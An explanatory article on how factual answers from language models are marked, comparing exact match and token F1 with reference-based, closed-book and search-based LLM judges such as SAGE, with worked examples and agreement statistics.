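# Marking factual answers by web search and reflection or by exact match and F1: why the scores differ

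## What are the ways to mark a model's answer to a factual question?

In research on language models, a factual question is one with a short answer that someone could look up, such as who wrote a book, when a king died, or which building is the tallest. Researchers put thousands of these questions to a model to estimate how much it knows and how often it gets facts wrong. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual task as answering questions that seek information, come without an accompanying passage, and have answers somewhere in a large body of text such as Wikipedia. A fixed set of these questions is a benchmark, and most benchmarks store a reference answer, or a list of accepted ones, with each question.

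A person or a program has to decide whether the text returned by the model under test (the candidate model) is right. Having people do this is expensive. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had three graduate researchers mark answers to questions from two benchmarks, but could not afford to do the same for the other three benchmarks in the study. Most marking is therefore automatic. There are four kinds of automatic marking, and the first has two versions.

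| Method | What it works from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison: exact match (EM) | answer, reference answer | 0 or 1 |
| String comparison: token F1 | answer, reference answer | a number from 0 to 1 |
| Reference-based judge | question, answer, reference answer | correct or incorrect |
| Closed-book judge | question, answer | correct or incorrect |
| Search-based evaluator | question, answer, web search results | correct or incorrect |

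### Comparing strings

Exact match and token F1 come from reading comprehension. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a segment of the passage given to the model, so comparing the model's segment with the reference segment is a fair test. Even so, people did not always choose the same segment. At least two further answers were collected for each development and test question, and human performance, measured by comparing annotators' answers, was a token F1 of 86.8%. Researchers in open-domain question answering later adopted both measures, although their models write answers in their own words.

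Before comparing anything, the scoring program tidies both strings, a step known as normalisation. The official SQuAD script, a copy of which sits on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does four things in order:

1. It puts all letters in lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation.
3. It deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. It reduces runs of spaces to single spaces.

"The Burj Khalifa." becomes "burj khalifa". EM then asks whether the two strings are identical:

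EM = 1 if the normalised answer equals any normalised reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let n be the number of words that the answer and the reference have in common. Precision, P, is n divided by the number of words in the answer. Recall, R, is n divided by the number of words in the reference. Token F1 is their harmonic mean:

token F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2n / (words in answer + words in reference), or 0 if n = 0.

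With several reference answers, the program computes token F1 against each one and keeps the highest value. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a trivia question that asks in which royal palace Henry VIII was born. The accepted answers are "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia", two names for one building. The answer "the Palace of Placentia" shares one word with the first, for a token F1 of 0.4, and all three words with the second, for a token F1 of 1. Its final token F1 is therefore 1, and its EM is also 1. If the benchmark had listed only "Greenwich Palace", the same correct answer would have received a token F1 of 0.4 and an EM of 0.

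Another example is the question "What is the tallest building in the world?", with the reference "Burj Khalifa" and the answer "The tallest building in the world is the Burj Khalifa in Dubai". Normalisation leaves nine words in the answer (tallest, building, in, world, is, burj, khalifa, in, dubai). The strings differ, so EM is 0. Both words of the reference appear in the answer, so recall is 2/2, but precision is 2/9, and token F1 is 4/11, or 0.36. The answer is correct but scores low because it is a full sentence and the reference is just a name.

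A wrong answer can get a higher token F1 than a right one. If the reference is "15 August 2012" and the answer is "16 August 2012", EM is correctly 0, but two of the three words match, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and token F1 is 0.67. An evaluator needs a cut-off to turn token F1 into a verdict of correct or incorrect. Badshah and colleagues set theirs at 0.5, which marks the wrong date as correct and the right building as incorrect.

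Neither example is unusual. Wan and colleagues compared token F1 with a language model's judgments on 1,176 answers. The wrong answers "June 3, 1943", given for "2 June 1943", and "Laurel McGraw Wagner", given for an illustrator named Lauren, both scored 0.67. "Second", given for "2", was right but scored 0. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) had already found the same pattern in *Tomayto, Tomahto*, which compared token F1 with human ratings. "June" and "every June" have an F1 of 0.66 but mean different things. Raters accepted "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" where the reference answer was "a computer", but its F1 was under 0.3.

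Moving the cut-off does not solve this, because a right answer and a wrong one can have the same score. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples, both with a token F1 of 0.5. "Joseph Biden" is correct when the reference answer is "Joe Biden". "2021" is incorrect when the reference answer is "Jan 20, 2021", under quiz competition rules that the paper adapts for marking models, because a question about a date requires the date. The number of words that must match depends on the question, which neither formula takes into account.

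Implementations of these measures also vary. The SQuAD script counts repeated words, so the second "in" of the Burj Khalifa answer adds to the total. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines token F1 over sets of words, so a repeated word counts once, and the same answer has eight words and scores 0.40. Wan and colleagues report a token F1 of 0 for "56,000" against "56000", but the SQuAD script deletes the comma and would give that answer full marks. These differences are small, but they mean that token F1 values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same code.

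String comparison is still used because it is fast and cheap. Li and colleagues timed the methods on 10,000 answers. EM and token F1 took 0.05 minutes each and cost nothing, while OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. String comparison also gives the same result every time, and anyone can see why an answer got its score.

### Language models as markers

A reference-based judge is a language model that receives the question, the candidate model's answer and the reference answer, and uses the reference to judge whether the candidate's answer is correct. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues used a simple prompt that listed these three items and asked whether the candidate was correct. In the SAGE study, Badshah and colleagues used GPT-4 with a similar prompt and called this judge RefGPT. It can match a sentence ending in "the Burj Khalifa in Dubai" with "Burj Khalifa",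 and distinguish 16 August from 15 August.

Marking an answer is fairly easy for a model that has a reference answer. Wan and colleagues had two of Google's Gemini models, one a fifth of the price of the other, mark the same 1,176 answers, and the two agreed on 97.62% of them. In the 28 disagreements, the cheaper model was wrong 15 times and the more expensive one 13 times. Model judges do miss some kinds of error, such as imprecise dates. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted "2018" when the question asked when something happened and the reference was "March 25, 2018".

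A reference-based judge also uses knowledge from its training. Kamalloo and colleagues discuss a question about the former name of Beijing, for which the benchmark accepts "Peking" and a model answered "Jicheng", which is also a former name of the city. A judge can't tell this by comparing the two strings, so to accept the answer it must draw on what it learned in training. The judge mostly compares the answer with the reference and uses a little remembered knowledge, in proportions that vary from question to question.

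A closed-book judge is a language model that receives the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and gives a verdict from memory. This makes it easy to apply to new questions, but its knowledge stops at the end of its training. Badshah and colleagues list other weaknesses found in earlier studies, including a bias toward long answers and a tendency to invent evidence for the verdict. In their own experiments, the main weakness was that the judges accepted wrong answers. For example, when asked who sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, one candidate model answered Erica Campbell, and the closed-book judges accepted this, although the singer was Melonie Daniels. Some models, acting as judges, accepted wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly as candidates.

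A search-based evaluator also needs no reference answer, but it looks up evidence before judging the answer. SAGE, built by Badshah and colleagues, searches the web three times, reflects after each search on what is still missing, and then returns a verdict with a written reason. In the theme-song case, it rejected the answer after finding pages that named Daniels.

### Measuring how well two markers agree

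To compare markers, researchers give them the same answers and count how often the verdicts coincide. The raw percentage can flatter. Suppose a person and an evaluator each mark 100 answers:

| | Evaluator: correct | Evaluator: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Person: incorrect | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 76 + 6 = 82 answers, which sounds respectable. But the evaluator approves of nearly everything, and it let through 14 of the 20 answers that the person rejected. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two markers with these habits would reach by luck. The person says "correct" 80% of the time and the evaluator 90%, so by chance they would both say it in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, and both say "incorrect" in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Expected agreement is 74%. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance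 as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 82% would give a kappa of 0.64 if both markers had split their verdicts evenly between right and wrong, because chance agreement would then be 50%. Kappa can therefore look low just because most answers in a sample are right, or most are wrong, so Badshah and colleagues also report macro-F1.

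Macro-F1 treats one marker's verdicts as the true labels and averages two F1 scores, one for the "correct" verdicts and one for the "incorrect" ones. The average is unweighted, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. In the table, with the person's verdicts as the labels, the two scores are 0.89 and 0.40, and macro-F1 is 0.65. Token F1 is a different measure that counts words rather than verdicts.

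### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions supply the SAGE results. Badshah and colleagues drew 300 questions at random from each.

- AmbigQA holds questions that have more than one valid answer because their wording is ambiguous.
- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- NQ-Open consists of real queries that people typed into Google Search, with 3,610 of them in its test set.
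- TriviaQA collects more than 95,000 questions with answers from trivia and quiz sources.
- FreshQA asks about recent events, to test whether a model's knowledge is up to date; the SAGE study used the version of 18 December 2024.

### Three things a score can measure

Kamalloo and colleagues mention an NQ-Open question about when the next episode of the television series *iZombie* airs. "February 26, 2018" and "May 07, 2018" are both correct, depending on when someone asks. Suppose the benchmark stores the February date and a model answers "26 February 2018". EM is 0 because the word order differs, and token F1 is 1 because it ignores order. Both scores measure agreement with the reference string. A reference-based judge should mark the answer correct because the two dates are the same day, so its verdict measures agreement with the reference's meaning. The answer was true for someone asking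 in the days before 26 February 2018 but false by the time the May episode was next, so neither kind of agreement establishes that it is true.

The validity of a score is the degree to which it measures what people think it measures. Most readers think a factuality score measures whether answers are true at a given date, so its validity is the degree to which it does that. The definition has to include the date because, without one, a question like the one about *iZombie* has no single right answer.

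String comparison relies on two assumptions, that a correct answer will match the reference in wording and that the reference is true and complete. A reference-based judge depends much less on wording but still mostly depends on the reference, even one that has gone out of date. A closed-book judge uses no reference and relies instead on knowledge that stops when its training ends. A search-based evaluator also uses no reference, and its score depends on what the search engine returned that day and how the evaluator read it. When two of these methods give the same answer different scores, the difference alone does not show where the error came from.

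## How does a search-and-reflection evaluator reach a verdict?

In SAGE, one language model writes search queries, summarises the results from an outside search service, reflects on how they bear on the answer, and then gives a verdict. *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) described the same loop under an earlier name, with nearly identical prompts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each served as both candidate and judge. The result tables shorten GPT-4o-mini to "GPT-4o", which is the name of a larger model.

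### The loop

Let x be the question and y the candidate model's answer. In round i, the evaluator writes a query qᵢ, condenses the search results into a summary Eᵢ, and writes a reflection rᵢ on what the summary means for the answer. It adds all three to a memory M, which starts empty. After N rounds, the evaluator returns a verdict v (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and a written reason ρ. Badshah and colleagues set N to 3.

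```
M ← empty
for i = 1 to N:
    qᵢ ← Query(x, M)
    Eᵢ ← Summarise(Search(qᵢ))
    rᵢ ← Reflect(x, y, Eᵢ)
    add (qᵢ, Eᵢ, rᵢ) to the end of M
(v, ρ) ← Judge(x, y, M)
```

Each round takes three model calls, one each for the query, the summary and the reflection. The verdict takes one more, so a full run of three rounds takes ten.

The model writes the first query from the question alone, without the candidate's answer, so a wrong answer cannot steer the search. The prompt instructs the model to identify the key names and dates in the question, and any ambiguity, such as a title that two books share. But the prompt's worked example is a question about the year of the Apollo 11 moon landing, and the sample query already contains the answer, "1969". A model that follows this example will put its own guess into the search.

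The search service returns up to three snippets per round, so three rounds yield at most nine. Each snippet has a title, some text and a web address. The summary step condenses each batch into a short neutral text, including any conflicts between the results. This step does not receive the candidate's answer, and its published template has no slot for the question, even though the summary is supposed to contain information relevant to the question.

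The model first sees the candidate's answer in the reflection step. It compares the answer with the summary, notes whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and lists what is missing. It is instructed not to make a final decision at this stage. The model then writes the next query using the question, the previous query, the evidence so far and the latest reflection, and is advised to add dates, synonyms, a subject area or a place. Because the reflection discusses the candidate's answer, the answer influences the search from the second round on.

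The loop has no early exit. It runs for three rounds even if the first snippet settles the question.

Before giving a verdict, the model receives the question, the answer, and all the summaries and reflections. It should return "True" if the evidence strongly confirms the answer and "False" if the evidence strongly conflicts with it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model may still return "True" when its own knowledge supports the answer and it is confident. If the search results are irrelevant, it should rely on the reflections and its own knowledge. In those cases, SAGE is in effect a closed-book judge even though it has searched, and only the written reason might reveal this.

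The prompt also allows the model to report insufficient information, but the output field accepts only "True" or "False". A verdict of incorrect can therefore mean that the evidence contradicts the answer or that the search found nothing to support it.

### An outdated answer, step by step

In baseball, a perfect game is one in which no batter on the opposing team reaches base. One of the published traces starts with the question "When was the last perfect game thrown in baseball?" The candidate model answered that Félix Hernández of the Seattle Mariners threw it on August 15, 2012. That answer had been right for almost eleven years. SAGE handled it as follows:

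1. **First query:** "last perfect game in MLB history" (MLB is Major League Baseball, the top North American league).
2. **Summary:** Domingo Germán of the New York Yankees threw the last one on June 28, 2023, against the Oakland Athletics.
3. **Reflection:** the candidate's answer gives 2012, the evidence gives 2023, and the answer is therefore out of date.
4. **Refined query:** "perfect game baseball MLB after 2012".
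5. **Verdict:** incorrect, because all the evidence points to Germán's game.

The trace shows two queries, although the default is three rounds, and it gives no results for the second. The second query was for more evidence against the candidate, but the first search had already settled the verdict. A second search could still have been useful for finding a perfect game later than Germán's, though a query with "after 2023" would have been better for that.

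The first query also narrowed the question from baseball to Major League Baseball. MLB.com's article *32-year-old journeyman throws first individual perfect game in Minors since 2017* reports that Thomas Pannone threw a minor-league perfect game for Nashville in 2026. The narrowing is sensible because most people who ask the question probably mean the major leagues, where Germán's was the 24th perfect game. The candidate's answer is wrong on either reading. But the evaluator chose a reading before it had any evidence and did not reconsider it later in the trace.

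Refinement mattered more in another published case, which asks which of two tennis players, Javier Frana or Sherwood Stewart, was born first. The first query, "Javier Frana birthday", returned Frana's date of birth in December 1966 but nothing about Stewart. The reflection recorded the gap, and the second query, "Sherwood Stewart tennis birthdate", returned June 6, 1946. The candidate had correctly said that Stewart was older but had put his birth in 1957. SAGE marked the answer correct and mentioned the error in the year only in its reason, so the verdict alone doesn't show it.

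### What each step adds

Badshah and colleagues tested which parts of the loop matter by comparing four versions of the evaluator with human verdicts. Each human verdict was the majority vote of three people who could see the reference answers. GPT-4o-mini was both candidate and judge. The "no search" version is a closed-book judge. "One search" sends a single query and judges directly from the three snippets. "One full round" adds the summary and the reflection, and "three rounds" is SAGE as normally run. The researchers also repeated the searches with Serper (the default, which returns Google results), Brave and Tavily. The figures are Cohen's kappa.

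| Benchmark and search service | No search | One search | One full round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Serper | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| AmbigQA, Brave | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| AmbigQA, Tavily | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA, Serper | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA, Brave | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, Tavily | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

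With Serper, the first search produces the largest single gain, raising kappa by 0.27 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on HotpotQA. Summary and reflection together add 0.09 on AmbigQA and 0.06 on HotpotQA. The two further rounds add 0.17 on AmbigQA but only 0.06 on HotpotQA, even though HotpotQA questions need facts from several pages and might be expected to benefit most from repeated searching. With 300 answers in each sample, a kappa in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The two gains of 0.06 on HotpotQA could therefore partly be chance, but the full rise there from 0.38 to 0.70 is far too large to be due to chance.

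The 0.91 is also a best case, because it was the joint highest of the nine AmbigQA results in the full study, where each of the three judges marked each of the three candidates. When GPT-4o-mini marked other models' answers instead of its own, kappa was 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for Gemini.

SAGE uses ten model calls and a closed-book judge uses one, so some of SAGE's advantage might come from the extra computation rather than the search. To test this, Badshah and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge each answer ten times from memory, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. Kappa rose to 0.52 on AmbigQA and 0.49 on HotpotQA. A vote among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B, did better, at 0.61 and 0.53, not far below the version of SAGE with one search. Repeated judging therefore helps, but verdicts from ten calls with search match human verdicts much more often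 than verdicts from ten calls without it.

The evaluator also does better when it writes a search query than when it searches with the original question. When the researchers removed the query-writing step, macro-F1 for GPT-4o-mini's answers fell from 0.96 to 0.84 on AmbigQA and from 0.85 to 0.82 on HotpotQA. For the other two candidates, it fell by 0.02 to 0.06. AmbigQA questions are ambiguous by design, so a rewritten query can plausibly help more there.

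#### The number of rounds

More rounds do not always improve the verdicts. Agreement dipped slightly at two rounds, peaked at three and declined at four. Badshah and colleagues attribute the dip to refined queries that were off topic, which the next round usually corrected. They attribute the decline at four to too many sources, which lengthen the memory and fill it with repeated or irrelevant material.

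The explanation for four rounds is plausible, but the one for two is harder to reconcile with the researchers' count of off-topic queries. They read the queries from 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. Eight of the first queries were off topic, as were six of the second and seven of the third, so refinement did not make queries go off topic more often. The count covers only failures of the three-round version, so it can't rule out the explanation, but chance could also explain the two-round result. The researchers chose three rounds because it worked best in tests on the same two benchmarks, and a setting picked that way will usually look a little better than it would on new questions.

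Extra searches do not always make fact-checking more accurate. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) built a system that checks single claims and searches only when the model is not confident. When they forced it to search at least twice for every claim, the cost of searching roughly doubled, and F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for true claims and from 0.67 to 0.64 for false ones. They argue that most of the claims were easy, so the additional results mainly added noise.

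*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a similar system on two sets of claims, AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck. Allowing a second round of retrieval raised the number of correct verdicts from 24 to 30 out of 63 on AVeriTeC, but lowered it from 33 to 31 out of 55 on ClimateCheck. When the same model received the right evidence directly, its accuracy was 87% and 71%, far above anything it reached by searching. The samples are tiny, but this gap is large enough to suggest that what the search returns matters more than how often the system searches.

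#### Search services, judges and prompts

SAGE's own results with other search services are consistent with this. On AmbigQA, three rounds with Tavily reached 0.70, less than a single full round with Serper. Switching from Serper to Tavily lowered the result by 0.21, more than the second and third rounds had added. For every service and benchmark, the three versions that search kept the same order, with three rounds best.

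On HotpotQA, a single Tavily search left kappa at 0.36, no better than with no search. Adding the summary and reflection steps raised it to 0.62. With Serper, where the snippets were presumably better, the same addition raised kappa by only 0.06. According to Badshah and colleagues, a judge that goes straight from poor snippets to a verdict tends to accept the answer anyway. The reflection step makes the model first check whether the snippets are sufficient.

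The loop also needs a capable judge. Badshah and colleagues tried four small open models in the role, with Serper and three rounds:

| Judge | Candidate | AmbigQA kappa | HotpotQA kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.50 |

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B with three rounds of search agreed with people less (0.30) than GPT-4o-mini did with no search (0.38). Mistral 7B often failed to follow the output format, and its accumulated notes on HotpotQA questions were too long for it to process at once. Newer models of similar size did better, so the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model by late 2026, probably understate what the same loop could do today.

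The exact wording of the prompts mattered much less. Removing the worked example from every prompt lowered the result by 0.03 on both benchmarks, and using three examples instead of one raised it by 0.01.

### Time and cost

Badshah and colleagues timed SAGE on 50 AmbigQA answers. It took about 27 seconds per answer, compared with about 3 seconds for the one-search version and under 2 for the closed-book judge. The ten model calls take about 23 of the 27 seconds because they must run one after another. The three searches take about 3 seconds in total. Answers are independent of each other, so a program can mark many at once and finish a 300-question benchmark in minutes.

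At April 2026 prices, marking one answer costs $0.0043 and marking all 300 AmbigQA answers costs about $1.28. The searches are quick but account for about 70% of the cost. In the earlier preprint, Badshah and colleagues counted 4,410 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 989 of output for each answer, which cost $0.0013 with GPT-4o-mini. Three Serper searches at the 2026 price add $0.003. The preprint's total was only $0.0022 per answer because Badshah and colleagues assumed a search price less than a third as high. They estimated that people would need 15 hours and $225 to mark the same 300 answers.

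### Evaluators for long answers

Evaluators that check a model's statements against retrieved text are older than SAGE, and the best-known ones mark long answers. A biography can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole would say little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split each text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score of a text y is:

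f(y) = number of facts in y that the source supports / number of facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts it does not decline to answer.

FActScore could split the Hernández answer into four facts: Hernández threw a perfect game, he threw it for the Mariners, the date was August 15, 2012, and no one has thrown one since. Three of the four are true, so f is 0.75, while SAGE marks the whole answer incorrect. SAGE's verdict is more useful for a question about the *last* perfect game, because the only false fact is the one the question asks about. For a biography, the FActScore method gives a much better idea of how much of the text a reader can trust.

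Min and colleagues first had people check the facts in biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT scored 58%. Because the checking cost $4 a biography, they also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true. Its scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. This overstates how accurately it judges individual facts, because the scores are averages, in which facts wrongly accepted cancel out facts wrongly rejected. No single version came that close for every model. The one within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it writes.

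FActScore explicitly measures only whether Wikipedia supports each fact. SAGE's verdicts depend instead on whatever the search service returned during those three rounds.

SAFE, a system from 2024, kept the splitting and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Badshah and colleagues contrast SAGE with earlier search-based evaluators, which they say typically send one query. This does not fit SAFE. As Xie and colleagues describe it, SAFE writes its queries one after another, for a fixed number of searches per claim, and then judges all the evidence together. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to five searches for one claim, and 13 calls in all:

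- two model calls to make the claim understandable on its own and check that it is relevant
- five model calls to write queries, and five searches
- one model call for the verdict

Searching in rounds predates SAGE, which adds a written summary and reflection after each search and applies the whole procedure to short answers.

Checking every claim separately takes a lot of work for long texts, and much of it is redundant because several claims about one person can lead the evaluator to the same pages. EAVer tries to avoid this by training one model to manage the whole process. The model extracts the claims from an answer, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise, it searches for the group, writes a short memo on the results, and uses the memo to judge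 all the claims.

To teach the model this routine, Zheng and colleagues had a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, produce 1,447 worked examples with access to the correct labels. They then trained Qwen3-8B on these examples. The trained model receives no labels when it marks new answers. The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels that was not used in training. The older systems used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The number of searches is an average over this benchmark and a second one.

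| Evaluator | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 (%) | Unsupported claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9 |

EAVer has the best macro-F1 here and used less than a tenth of the searches that FActScore, SAFE or FIRE needed. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 judging from memory by less than two points, so a strong recent model can judge many of these claims correctly without looking anything up. The gap was wider on the second benchmark, 73.4 against 65.1, although EAVer had trained on answers from the same collection. Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench. Its way of saving searches could also fail on facts that change, because a model that learned about Hernández before June 2023 could be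 highly confident in the 2012 date and never check it.

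## How far apart are the scores, and how much of the gap is only wording?

Badshah and colleagues marked the same answers with every method in the SAGE study, so the scores are comparable. Each row below covers one candidate's answers to 300 questions, and all figures are percentages. The last three columns show the SAGE scores with each of the three models as judge.

| Candidate | Benchmark | EM | Token F1 | RefGPT | SAGE, GPT-3.5 | SAGE, GPT-4o-mini | SAGE, Gemini |
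|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AmbigQA | 50 | 63 | 67 | 64 | 70 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | FreshQA | 25 | 35 | 35 | 43 | 37 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 34 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 54 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | NQ-Open | 36 | 53 | 56 | 69 | 70 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 74 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 85 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AmbigQA | 47 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FreshQA | 29 | 39 | 45 | 47 | 57 | 53 |
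| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 34 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | NQ-Open | 32 | 48 | 54 | 69 | 67 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 76 | 84 | 80 | 85 | 87 | 80 |
| Gemini | AmbigQA | 53 | 66 | 67 | 63 | 64 | 67 |
| Gemini | FreshQA | 33 | 44 | 54 | 49 | 54 | 61 |
| Gemini | HotpotQA | 35 | 50 | 53 | 50 | 51 | 55 |
| Gemini | NQ-Open | 36 | 53 | 56 | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Gemini | TriviaQA | 79 | 86 | 82 | 87 | 88 | 82 |

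EM gives the lowest score in every row. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o-mini scores 32% under EM and 69% under SAGE with GPT-3.5 as judge. On TriviaQA, Gemini scores 79% under EM and 82% under SAGE with Gemini itself as judge.

The candidates had to reason step by step and finish with "So the answer is:" and a short answer. EM presumably scores only the short answer, since a whole paragraph of reasoning would almost never match a reference exactly. The short answers make this a fairly easy test for EM, which does much worse when models answer in full sentences.

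### What the SAGE columns measure

The caption of the published table describes the SAGE columns as agreement with RefGPT. This is almost certainly a mistake, and the columns give the share of answers that SAGE accepted. There are several reasons to think so:

- The earlier preprint by Badshah and colleagues prints nearly the same numbers as the "raw performance" of the candidates. Of the 96 scores that appear in both versions, 94 are the same after rounding.
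- The published paper has a separate table of agreement with RefGPT, and its figures are different. When GPT-3.5 marks its own AmbigQA answers, agreement is 80%, not 64%.
- The text beside the table compares that 64% with the candidate's token F1 of 63%, which makes sense only if both are scores for the candidate.
- The same table covers closed-book judges. GPT-3.5 has 91% for its own NQ-Open answers without search and 69% with SAGE. If these figures were agreement with RefGPT, searching would have made the judge much worse, the opposite of the paper's main result.

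Two scores changed between the preprint and the current version. One is a SAGE score, GPT-4o-mini's mark for its own AmbigQA answers, which rose from 59% to 63%. Separately, one FreshQA score is 38.3% in the text but 37% in the table. These differences could change the averages below by at most half a point.

### From exact match to SAGE in two steps

RefGPT lets us split the gap between EM and SAGE into two steps. It uses the same references as EM, so the change in score from EM to RefGPT is mostly due to wording. SAGE then searches the web instead of using references. The table averages scores over the three candidates and, for SAGE, also over the three judges. Changes are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded scores.

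| Benchmark | EM | RefGPT | SAGE | Wording step (EM to RefGPT) | Search step (RefGPT to SAGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 50.0 | 65.7 | 64.7 | +16 | −1 |
| FreshQA | 29.0 | 44.7 | 48.3 | +16 | +4 |
| HotpotQA | 34.3 | 51.0 | 51.6 | +17 | +1 |
| NQ-Open | 34.7 | 55.3 | 68.3 | +21 | +13 |
| TriviaQA | 76.3 | 81.0 | 83.7 | +5 | +3 |
| All five | 44.9 | 59.5 | 63.3 | +15 | +4 |

The wording step accounts for about four-fifths of the average gap between EM and SAGE. Replacing EM with a reference-based judge would therefore close most of the gap without any web searches. The wording step is small on TriviaQA, probably because that benchmark stores alternative names for many answers.

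*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) also supports the view that EM errs mainly by rejecting right answers. It compared several evaluators on 7,500 answers from the same five benchmarks, using a looser form of EM that accepts any answer containing a reference. Even this form wrongly accepted only 11 answers, so nearly all of its mistakes were rejections. However, the human markers who decided what counted as a mistake could see the references, so they would probably have passed an outdated answer that matched an outdated reference.

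The wording step also includes the judge's own mistakes. In the DAFE study, five models judged answers with the reference in the prompt. Their macro-F1 against human verdicts ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 on HotpotQA but only from 0.61 to 0.84 on FreshQA. Asked when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins, the candidate answered January 1, 2023, but the reference was November 24, 2024. The judge marked the answer correct, with the explanation that it matched the information provided. RefGPT is based on GPT-4, a stronger judge than some of these, but some of the 16 points on FreshQA could still come from such errors.

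### What the search step mixes together

The largest search step is on NQ-Open, even though FreshQA is the benchmark designed for facts that change. Badshah and colleagues ran their experiments in 2025 with a version of FreshQA from December 2024, so its references were fairly new. NQ-Open is years older, so many of its references may be out of date.

Each comparison between RefGPT and SAGE covers 300 questions, with opposite verdicts on about one answer in five, so its standard error is about 2.6 points. The changes on the other four benchmarks could therefore be mostly chance, but the 13-point change on NQ-Open is too large to be mostly chance.

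At least three things can move a score in the search step:

- **Outdated references.** If the candidate gives the current answer and the reference is old, RefGPT should reject it and SAGE should accept it. If the candidate gives the old answer, the verdicts are reversed. The two cases cancel out in the total, so a benchmark could have many outdated references and still show no change.
- **Incomplete references.** An answer can be right and simply missing from the list. SAGE can find support for it, while RefGPT has to know that it is also acceptable. This mostly pushes the SAGE score up.
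- **Leniency.** SAGE sometimes accepts wrong answers, for example when it falls back on memory. Closed-book judges accepted 87% of the NQ-Open answers on average, compared with SAGE's 68%.

The choice of judge affects the score. On FreshQA, Gemini's answers scored 49% with GPT-3.5 as the SAGE judge and 61% with Gemini as the judge. The answers and the facts were the same, so the 12-point difference must come from how the two judges searched or read the results. The average difference between the most and least generous judge was 3 points on AmbigQA, 10 on FreshQA, 5 on HotpotQA, 6 on NQ-Open and 7 on TriviaQA. On every benchmark except NQ-Open, this difference is larger than the effect of the search step.

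Each of the three candidates also got its highest FreshQA score when it was its own judge. Badshah and colleagues write that such self-preference is absent under SAGE, and the pattern does not appear on the other four benchmarks. With only three candidates it could be a coincidence, but a judge and a candidate with the same outdated knowledge would be most likely to agree on FreshQA.

A comparison with AmbigQA suggests that the NQ-Open reference lists leave out many acceptable answers. AmbigQA takes its questions from NQ-Open and lists answers for the different ways of reading each one. SAGE accepts a similar share of answers on both benchmarks, 65% on AmbigQA and 68% on NQ-Open, while RefGPT accepts 66% on AmbigQA but only 55% on NQ-Open. If SAGE were simply lenient on this type of question, it should accept more answers than RefGPT on AmbigQA as well, and it does not. The two samples contain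 different questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

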